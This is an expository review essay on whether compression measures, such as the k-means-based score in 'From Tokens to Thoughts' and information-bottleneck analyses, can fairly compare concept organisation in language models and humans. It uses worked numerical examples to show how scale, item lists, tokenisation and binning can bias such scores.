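The first sum runs over clusters and the second over items. I(X;C) is the number of bits that a cluster label reveals about which item it stands for, assuming all items are equally likely. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the center of its cluster. Unlike the information bottleneck (IB), the score has no separate variable for what the categories should be informative about.

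If each of Rosch's 552 items had its own cluster, complexity would be 9.11 bits and distortion would be zero. If all the items shared one cluster, complexity would be zero, and L would equal the average squared distance from the overall center. Useful categories should lie between these extremes.

In all three data sets, the models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories for most of the cluster counts tested. Static embeddings had the lowest scores, followed by contextual embeddings. Human categories were also less compact by a second measure, the average entropy of the vectors within a cluster.

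Shani and colleagues also followed these measures through training, using 57 saved copies of OLMo-7B, an open model. The copies range from 1,000 to 557,000 training steps, or about 4 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens. Agreement with human categories rose quickly at first and then slowly, with a lot of noise. The layer with the best agreement moved from layer 28 toward the middle of the network. L also changed quickly at first and then slowly. The researchers interpret this as rapid learning of concepts followed by a reorganization that makes them more efficient. The evidence comes from one model, so others may develop differently.

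They also asked whether models with lower scores perform better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They found no significant correlation across 13 instruction-tuned models (r = −0.202, p = 0.508). With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 would have been significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible. But the result gives no reason to treat L as a measure of model capability.

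### The case for compression in models and richness in people

Shani and colleagues give a plausible reason why people and models might organize concepts differently. A language model learns from statistical regularities in text, so it benefits from representing words that occur in similar contexts by similar vectors. People also use categories to infer causes, plan actions, recognize objects through several senses and communicate with others. A category that serves all these purposes may have to include statistically dissimilar items. Human categories could therefore score as inefficient because they support flexible thinking.

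Models of very different sizes partly recover human categories but largely miss typicality, and their clusters mostly score better (lower) on L than the human categories do. Shani and colleagues can cite this consistent pattern in support of their reading, since it shows that the low scores do not depend on one unusual model. One would also expect this pattern if the models had saved bits by discarding the distinctions behind typicality.

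The researchers acknowledge that they worked mainly in English and only with text, that the classic data may be biased or miss some of the complexity of human thought, and that other models or representations might behave differently. They also note that context-free vectors may not show how well a model adapts a concept to its context, and that experience, social interaction and culture shape human concepts. The way the score itself works is a more serious problem, and none of these limits covers it.

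### Why the human categories start at a disadvantage

For a given number of clusters, k-means searches for the grouping with the smallest average squared distance to the cluster centers, which is exactly the distortion term in L. The best k-means solution therefore has a distortion at least as low as that of the same number of human categories, whatever the model's vectors are. Human categories could have lower distortion only if k-means had failed to find the best grouping.

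Suppose a model represents four animals as points on a line, with *robin* at 0, *penguin* at 6, *trout* at 8 and *salmon* at 10.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L at beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin / trout and salmon | 1.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Robin / penguin, trout and salmon | 0.81 | 2.00 | 2.81 |

The k-means solution in the second row scores much better than the human categories, even though it classifies the penguin as a fish. It would score better at any positive value of beta, because it has both lower complexity and lower distortion.

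L measures how well a grouping fits the model's vectors, so the example doesn't depend on how people think about penguins, and the human categories get a different score for every model. Human categories might score better than the model's clusters if researchers instead measured how well each grouping fits people's judgments of how similar the animals are. In the color studies, human vocabularies came close to the limit of efficiency in a space based on human vision. The two results are compatible because they concern different spaces and measures.

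The score also isn't evidence that people trade compression for meaning. Such a trade should give human categories higher complexity but lower distortion, but with the same number of clusters, their distortion can't be lower than that of the best k-means solution. If human categories are richer, it must be in a way that L doesn't measure, such as their usefulness for planning or explaining. Shani and colleagues make a similar point when they appeal to needs beyond statistical efficiency, but they didn't measure any.

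### What the item lists contribute

The complexity term depends only on how many items each category contains. For a fixed number of categories, it is highest when they are all the same size. Dividing the 48 items in Rosch's 1973 study into eight categories of six would give a complexity of 3 bits. If one category contained 41 of the items and the other seven contained one each, complexity would be only 1.01 bits. This difference of almost 2 bits favors the second grouping in L, even though that grouping is nearly useless.

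In everyday life, categories differ greatly in how many members they have and how often people mention them, but in these data the experimenters chose how many items to list under each category. A longer or shorter list would change the human complexity score without any change in how people think.

The published scores suggest that L depends heavily on category size. In the comparison with MMLU, L ranges from 1.32 to 2.47 across the 13 models. Eight equal-sized categories would score 3 even with no distortion. If the researchers used at least eight clusters for these scores, the models' clusters must be very uneven in size, and the human categories would score worse on complexity alone.

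The lists also affect the measures of compactness. The experimenters needed poor examples, such as a bat for birds and a bandaid for clothing, to study typicality and uncertain membership. A category that contains such items will usually be more spread out than a list of robins, sparrows and finches, so its high entropy partly reflects the design of the experiment. L also doesn't distinguish good examples from poor ones, because every item counts as a full member of its category.

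### Bits and squared distances

Another problem with L is that it adds bits to squared distances, which depend on the scale of the vectors. Take four points at 0, 1, 10 and 11. Two clusters, {0, 1} and {10, 11}, have a complexity of 1 bit and a distortion of 0.25. A single cluster has no complexity, but its distortion is 25.25. Dividing all the points by ten leaves their arrangement the same and reverses the result:

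| Points | L with two clusters | L with one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10, 11 | 1.25 | 25.25 |
| 0, 0.1, 1, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Dividing the vectors by ten has the same effect as dividing beta by 100. Setting beta to 1 for every model therefore gives them all the same trade-off only if their vectors are on a common scale. The IB studies avoid this problem because they measure both complexity and accuracy in bits.

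This argument comes from the definition of L, and the size of the effect depends on how much the scale of the vectors varies between models. Scale mainly affects comparisons between models, layers and stages of training. If vectors become longer from one layer to the next, for example, contextual embeddings would have higher scores than static ones even with the same clusters. Likewise, L could change during OLMo's training because the vectors grew or shrank, even if the concepts weren't reorganized. Scale doesn't explain why k-means beats human categories within a single model, since both use the same vectors.

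How a model splits words into tokens can also change the scale. A two-token word's vector is the average of two vectors, and if the two are unrelated and equally variable, the average has half the variance of either one. More splitting therefore tends to lower distortion and make a model look better at compression. In the comparison with MMLU, Gemma models have four of the five highest (worst) scores, and Gemma's tokenizer splits the items less than those of the other families compared.

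Shani and colleagues also translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian with Google Translate and found stronger compression than in English, especially in smaller models. They attribute this to limited training data in those languages, but tokenization could also explain it. Tokenizers built mainly on English text tend to split words from other languages into more parts, which would lower the score in the same way. Comparing only words that each model stores as a single token would help separate the two explanations.

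Shani and colleagues tested how sensitive their results are to beta, using the ratio of distortion to complexity. As beta rose, the ratio stayed fairly flat for encoders and changed more for decoders, which they interpret as evidence that encoders have more stable concepts. But if the clusters stay the same and the ratio is beta × D / I(X;C), the ratio must rise linearly with beta. The slope is smaller when D is small, and D is smaller for shorter vectors. The test may therefore reflect a difference in scale rather than in concepts.

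### Asking models about typicality

The typicality correlations don't have these problems, because they don't use L and cosine similarity ignores vector length. They are better evidence that static embeddings lack fine distinctions. But a model may be able to express a distinction that the cosine similarity between two of its vectors doesn't reveal.

How well a model's vectors predict human typicality depends on the type of model. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, tested models on 27 categories. They measured human typicality by how many people named an item when given 30 seconds to list members of its category. For each model, they compared an item's vector with the average vector of all the category's items. The best correlation for a language model was 0.43, from MiniLM, a small model that produces vectors for whole sentences.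 GloVe reached 0.42 and XLNet only 0.09. The best vision model reached 0.15, but adding predictions from AlexNet, an early vision network, to MiniLM's raised the correlation to 0.50. Some of what makes an item typical may therefore be easier to learn from images than from text, although adding a second predictor can only improve the fit.

Direct questions produce higher correlations. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the typicality of items from 1 to 10. They repeated each question ten times, averaged the ratings, and compared the resulting ranks with lists people had produced in five countries.

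| Language | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|
| French | 0.74 |
| English | 0.69 |
| German | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | 0.17 |

The differences between languages may reflect the human data as much as the model. The Portuguese lists came from children, and the German ones from only 20 people. When Gupta and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini in German, its ratings agreed better with the English human data (correlation above 0.58) than with the German data. This could mean that the model applies an English view of typicality to other languages, or that the German data are less reliable. The correlations are averages over eight categories, with high agreement for animals and generally low agreement for professions, vegetables and vehicles.

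Earlier studies that questioned models directly also found that agreement with human ratings varies by category. *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection* (2023) reports moderate correlations between ChatGPT's ratings and human ones, but rather low correlations for birds in two languages. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4* (2023), GPT-4 rated how typical book descriptions were of the mystery or romance genre. Its ratings correlated with average human ratings at more than 0.90 when the set included books from outside the genre, which are easy to recognize as poor examples. The correlation was above 0.70 among books within the genre.

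A third method compares the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, instead of using its vectors or asking it for ratings. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used pairs of Italian sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one with an item that people readily name and the other with an item they rarely name. A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the sentence with the more typical item. Llama 3.1 70B was almost 20 percent more accurate on pairs with a large difference in typicality than on pairs with a small one. In the data of Shani and colleagues, the same model's static embeddings correlate with human typicality at only 0.12 to 0.16. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the sentence test covers different items in another language, but they suggest that the model encodes some information about typicality that its static embeddings don't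 reflect.

High correlations between human typicality ratings and a model's answers to direct questions do not prove that the model organizes concepts as people do. Psychology textbooks often use robins and penguins to explain typicality, and Gupta and colleagues included that example in their prompt. Published typicality ratings may also be in a model's training data. To separate knowledge from memorization and from effects of the chosen method, researchers could have the models in Shani and colleagues' study rate newly collected items. They could then compare those ratings with each model's static and contextual embeddings and with ratings from people who had never discussed the items.

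## When a human score and a model score can be compared

The language model Qwen 2.5 32B resembles people in one study but not in another. Imel and Zaslavsky found that its instruction-tuned version names colors in a reasonably similar way to English speakers. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, similarities between the model's static embeddings barely correlate with human typicality ratings (about 0.1 in both of the larger data sets). The human results also differ, with vocabularies that are close to optimal in the color studies but categories that look inefficient in the embedding study.

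The two studies could both be right, because a compression score depends on at least six choices and they differ on all of them. The table lists these choices for seven cases, including a recent study of language models, *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Compressed material | Relevant information | Source of the distances | Need distribution | Optimum | Scored data |
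|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color words (Zaslavsky and colleagues) | Speakers' beliefs about a color | The color meant | Human vision (CIELAB) | Inferred from color names | IB curve, by numerical search | People's names |
| Container names (Zaslavsky and colleagues) | Speakers' beliefs about a container | The container meant | People's sorting of photographs | Inferred from container names | IB curve, by numerical search | People's names |
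| Image errors (Caglar and colleagues) | Categories of photographs | The category, weighted by the cost of each error | Costs fitted to each observer's errors | Frequencies in the experiment | Best curve for the fitted costs | People's and models' answers |
| Color game (Chaabouni and colleagues) | Beliefs about a color, as in the human model | The color meant | Human vision (CIELAB) | Uniform | IB curve, by numerical search | Networks' words |
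| Color names in language models (Imel and Zaslavsky) | Beliefs about a color, as in the human model | The color meant | Human vision (CIELAB) | As in the human model | IB curve, by numerical search | Models' answers |
| Word embeddings (*From Tokens to Thoughts*) | Words on a list | No separate variable | Each model's own vectors | Equal for all listed words | No curve; k-means clusters for comparison | Models' internal vectors |
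| Training as compression (Conklin and colleagues) | Tokens of web text | The tokens that follow | Angles in each model's own vectors | Frequency in the text sample | Assumed straight line | Models' internal vectors |

The results of Imel and Zaslavsky's study can reasonably be compared with those of the study on human color words, because the two differ mainly in who does the naming. The studies of human color words and of embeddings would contradict each other only if they scored the same answers with the same distances and need distribution and reached opposite conclusions.

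The source of the distances can reverse a verdict by itself. In an earlier example, a model placed a robin, a penguin, a trout and a salmon on a line at 0, 6, 8 and 10. Suppose that people also place them on a line but put the penguin at 2, closer to the robin. These are the scores (L) for two ways of grouping the animals, at a beta of 1, where lower is better:

| Grouping | L with the model's distances | L with people's distances |
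|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin / trout and salmon | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| Robin / penguin, trout and salmon | 2.81 | 9.48 |

Each grouping scores better in the space it came from. A researcher with only the first column would conclude that people categorize inefficiently, and one with only the second would conclude that the model does. A researcher with both would see that people and the model disagree about penguins.

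### Equal scores with different categories

Even when a person's score and a model's score are comparable, the scores can be equal while the categories differ. For example, six colors, numbered 1 to 6, might be equally spaced on a ring, and people might need to mention each one equally often. If a person groups them as {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and a model groups them as {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 1}, with one word per group, then each uses three words equally often. Both therefore have a complexity of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

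Their accuracy is also equal, because turning the ring by one step changes one system into the other. If a speaker is 80 percent sure of the color and gives each of its neighbors 10 percent, accuracy is 1.12 bits for both. A system that paired opposite colors (14, 25 and 36) would have the same complexity but an accuracy of 0.66 bits. The information bottleneck therefore penalizes scattered categories, but it gives the person's compact categories and the model's the same score.

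A direct comparison of the categories can. Each of the six colors has a different combination of names in the two systems, so the combinations have an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits. The systems therefore share

1.585 + 1.585 − 2.585 = 0.585 bits,

and their normalized information distance (NID) is 1 − 0.585/1.585, or about 0.63. For comparison, the 2018 study found an average NID of 0.31 between maps of the most common color names in real languages and in their optimal systems. In practical terms, suppose the person matches each of the model's words to one of her own that shares a color with it: 23 to 12, 45 to 34 and 61 to 56. She will still put the color in the wrong category half of the time.

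The tie depends on all the colors being needed equally often. If colors 1 and 2 each made up 30 percent of what people talk about and the others 10 percent each, complexity would be 1.37 bits for the person's system and 1.52 bits for the model's. The categories would be unchanged, so the need distribution alone can make a person's complexity differ from a model's.

Real colors are less symmetrical than this ring, which is why shifting a real vocabulary around the hue circle usually makes it less efficient. But Carlsson and colleagues found many efficient vocabularies that resemble no surveyed language, so the problem also arises without perfect symmetry.

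### Information inside a deterministic network

When many colors share a word, the word alone doesn't reveal which one the speaker saw. The vectors inside a neural network can be different. A deterministic network always turns the same input into the same vector. If no two inputs share a vector, the vector identifies the input, and no uncertainty about it remains:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = H(X),

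where X is the input and T is the vector. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, this comes to 12 bits in every layer, both before and after training. With inputs that vary continuously, it is infinite. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) states this result for networks with several common activation functions, the formulas that turn a neuron's total input into its output.

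Researchers can lower the measured information in a model's vectors by recording them less precisely. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.10, 0.11, 0.90 and 0.91 for four equally likely inputs. The exact output carries 2 bits of information about the input. If researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into two equal bins and record only the bin, 1 bit remains, and with a single bin, none remains. The network is the same in all three cases, so the apparent compression comes from the binning.

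This problem is at the center of a long dispute about deep learning. In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky, who later worked together on the color study, proposed analyzing the layers of a network as an information bottleneck. Two years later, Tishby tested the idea with Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, who later coauthored *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They trained a small network to sort 4,096 patterns into two classes and divided each neuron's output into 30 bins to estimate how much information the layers held about the input. The estimate first rose and then fell. They suggested that this later compression explains why deep networks generalize well to new inputs.

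Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result and then changed the activation function. The original network used tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, more outputs fall into the two end bins and the information measured by binning drops. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the measured information kept rising, yet the network generalized well. Other networks compressed but generalized poorly.

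Saxe and colleagues also trained a network on 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs eventually fell, but its total information about the input did not. A measure of overall complexity can therefore miss this selective forgetting.

Their most important finding for comparisons is that networks that compute exactly the same function can have different amounts of measured information. For example, one layer could multiply a signal by a number c and the next divide it by c. The output is the same whatever c is. But if the signal has a variance of 1 and researchers add noise with a variance of 1 between the layers to make the information finite, the result is

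½ log₂(1 + c²).

This is 0.5 bits when c is 1 and 3.3 bits when c is 10. If two networks with identical behavior can differ this much, a difference between a person's score and a network's internal score need not reflect any difference in what they can do.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, built the noise into the network, so the information was finite and related to how the network worked. A small amount of noise hardly affected performance; a network that read handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with a noise level of 0.1. In some of these networks, information about the input fell during training because the vectors for inputs of the same class moved closer together. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same clustering in deterministic networks, where the binned measure tracks it. The earlier studies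 had therefore observed a real change in the vectors, but not a loss of information.

Later work has mostly supported this interpretation. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews the literature, finds mixed evidence on generalization, and concludes that the reported compression is often geometric. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the compression in tanh networks to injected randomness. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still lists the difficulty of estimating information and the unclear link with generalization as problems.

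In the most careful recent test, *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks with neurons that output only 0 or 1, so the information is finite without added noise or binning. But with 10,000 images, they could estimate the information reliably only for layers of up to about ten neurons. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million possible output patterns. If every image produces a different pattern, the estimate is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, even if the true value is much higher.

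Most of these networks compressed, often ending with at least 25 percent less information than at their peak, but compression did not reliably indicate good performance. Nothnagel and Geiger report 19 correlations between a layer's information and the network's accuracy on held-out data. More compressed layers went with significantly lower accuracy in 12 of them and significantly higher accuracy in four, while the other three were not significant. One explanation is that a network can lose information either by discarding irrelevant details or by failing to learn the task. The evidence comes from small networks and their narrowest layers, so it doesn't settle the question for large models.

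The argument about deterministic networks applies almost literally to language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard next-token prediction models, two different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors, both before and after training. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. They also devised an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors of one layer. Exceptions are possible, for instance when developers round a model's numbers to save memory.

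In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, the complexity term measures the information lost when the researchers sort the model's vectors into clusters. The vectors themselves still contain that information, though the rest of the network may make little use of it. A limited vocabulary avoids this problem for both people and models, because the words themselves leave out information about what the speaker meant.

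### Efficient categories with different causes

You can't tell from a finished naming system's score what produced the system. In the example with four animals, suppose one community uses only *mammal* and *bird* because its speakers weigh accuracy against complexity with a beta of 2, while a second community uses the same two words because it copied them. Their naming systems are identical, so every score based on those systems is identical too.

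The difference would appear if conditions changed, for example if everyone had binoculars and were 95 percent sure which animal they had seen, instead of 80 percent. Separate words for hares and rabbits would then be worthwhile even at a beta of 2. The first community should begin to distinguish them, while the second would carry on as before. A language model could resemble the second community, since it learns from text by people whose vocabularies are already efficient.

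The goal is as uncertain as the process. Someone who cared only whether an animal can fly would also want two words that separate these mammals from these birds. The information bottleneck would give her system the same good score, although she did not care about telling the listener as much as possible about the animal. Different mixtures of learning and communication can also produce efficient vocabularies, so a model's efficiency is weak evidence that it shares a human motive or learning process.

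### Compression as a predictor of benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues describe the training of a language model as lossy compression. They measured how much a model's internal vectors reveal about the text it has just read, which they call complexity, and about the text that follows, which they call expressivity. The calculation has four steps:

1. They run the model on 10,000 samples of web text and collect the vector for every token in every layer.
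2. They scale each vector to the same length and compare its direction with 100 random directions. This gives 100 shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for closer directions.
3. They average the shares over all tokens in a layer and calculate the entropy of the result, as a fraction of the maximum.
4. They repeat this for each group of tokens with the same label, such as every occurrence of *the*, and subtract the average entropy within groups from the overall entropy.

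The result is called complexity if the label is the token just read, and expressivity if it is the next token. Conklin and colleagues average both measures over the layers and define optimality as expressivity divided by complexity. They also use labels of two to four tokens to study the effect of context.

A simplified case with two directions and two equally frequent tokens shows what the method measures. If one token has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has 0.1 and 0.9, the estimated information is 0.53 bits. If training moves the vectors closer together, so that the shares become 0.6 and 0.4 for one token and the reverse for the other, the estimate falls to 0.03 bits. In both cases, the exact vector still identifies the token and so carries 1 bit of information about it. Forgetting here means that distinctions between vectors become small, so the study is consistent with the proof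 that prompts remain recoverable. Conklin and colleagues don't claim to measure the true entropy of the vectors, only to provide an estimate that allows comparisons on the same text.

In OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published training stages, complexity and expressivity both rose early in training. Complexity then slowly fell while expressivity held steady, so optimality improved. The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar course, but the 1-billion-parameter version did not come close to the assumed limit. Using 50 random directions instead changed the values but not the overall pattern.

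Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. These are the rank correlations with the models' combined benchmark scores:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is how much information the vectors contain about whether people preferred or rejected an answer. It was the best predictor, but the preferred answers were often also more relevant or more correct, which may explain much of its predictive power. Optimality predicted results on every type of task except following instructions, where its correlation was only 0.07.

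A correlation of 0.52 across six families is good evidence of an association, at least among open models. It doesn't show that compression improves performance, because models in one family share data and training methods, and a better training recipe could improve both optimality and benchmark scores. Conklin and colleagues suggest using optimality to decide when to stop training or which version of a model to keep, but they have not yet tested either use.

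"Optimality" also needs careful interpretation. The researchers could not compute the IB curve for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens, so they assumed that the best possible expressivity equals complexity, though they acknowledge that the true curve may lie below this line. Where the curve bends, the ratio of accuracy to complexity favors simple systems over equally optimal complex ones. In the animal example, two words have a ratio of 1, while four strict words have a ratio of only 0.64, even though no system of that complexity can be more accurate.

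The line is not a strict limit for single tokens either, because a vector also contains information from earlier words, which can help predict the next one. If complexity counts only the current token, expressivity could therefore exceed it.

This measure differs from the compression score in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, which was not significantly related to MMLU performance. Conklin and colleagues use running text rather than isolated words, define relevance as what comes next in the text, and consider only the direction of the vectors rather than squared distances. A model could therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

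The two findings may also be statistically compatible, because *From Tokens to Thoughts* compared only 13 models, too few to rule out a link as strong as the one Conklin and colleagues found. Conklin and colleagues did not score any people, so their results can't show whether models compress language better or worse than humans do.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model that accepts images names household containers as efficiently as French speakers do. The speakers and the model should name the same photographs in French, under the same instructions. Comparing the speakers' words with the model's internal vectors would be a different study, and would need a human counterpart to the vectors, such as judgments of how similar the containers are.

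The researchers should also collect a similar number of answers from people and from the model. If 30 people name each photograph once and the model does so once, only the human categories can have gradual boundaries. Asking the model 30 times would help, but its variation would be more like one speaker's indecision than disagreement among speakers. Some of the people should therefore name the photographs repeatedly, so that the researchers can separate indecision from disagreement.

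The researchers should use the same need distribution for both sets of names, ideally one estimated from recordings of how often people mention each kind of container. Inferring need from the French names might favor the French speakers. The researchers should also repeat the analysis with a uniform need distribution to see whether the result changes.

Researchers could measure the distances between photographs by asking a separate group of people to sort them, then asking the model to do the same. Scoring the human and model vocabularies with both sets of distances would show whether one vocabulary is less efficient in both cases or whether each is more efficient with its own side's distances. The scores should use the same units and the same method of finding the optimum. Neither side's categories must come from an algorithm, such as k-means, that minimizes the same distortion the score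 measures.

The researchers should report both how efficient each vocabulary is and how far the model's categories are from the French ones. A gNID of 0.2 is hard to interpret without a baseline, which they could get by splitting the French speakers at random into two halves and measuring the gNID between them. If the model is no farther from either half than the halves are from each other, its naming is about as close to French naming as the data can show. To see how hard it is to get a good efficiency score, they could also score artificial vocabularies whose categories are equally compact but placed differently.

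Explaining why the model's categories are efficient requires a further experiment. The researchers could photograph newly designed containers with no established names and teach people and the model invented words for them. Both would then play a communication game in which the researchers change which containers the players have to tell apart. If the model responds to communicative need as people do, its categories should shift in the same direction as theirs.
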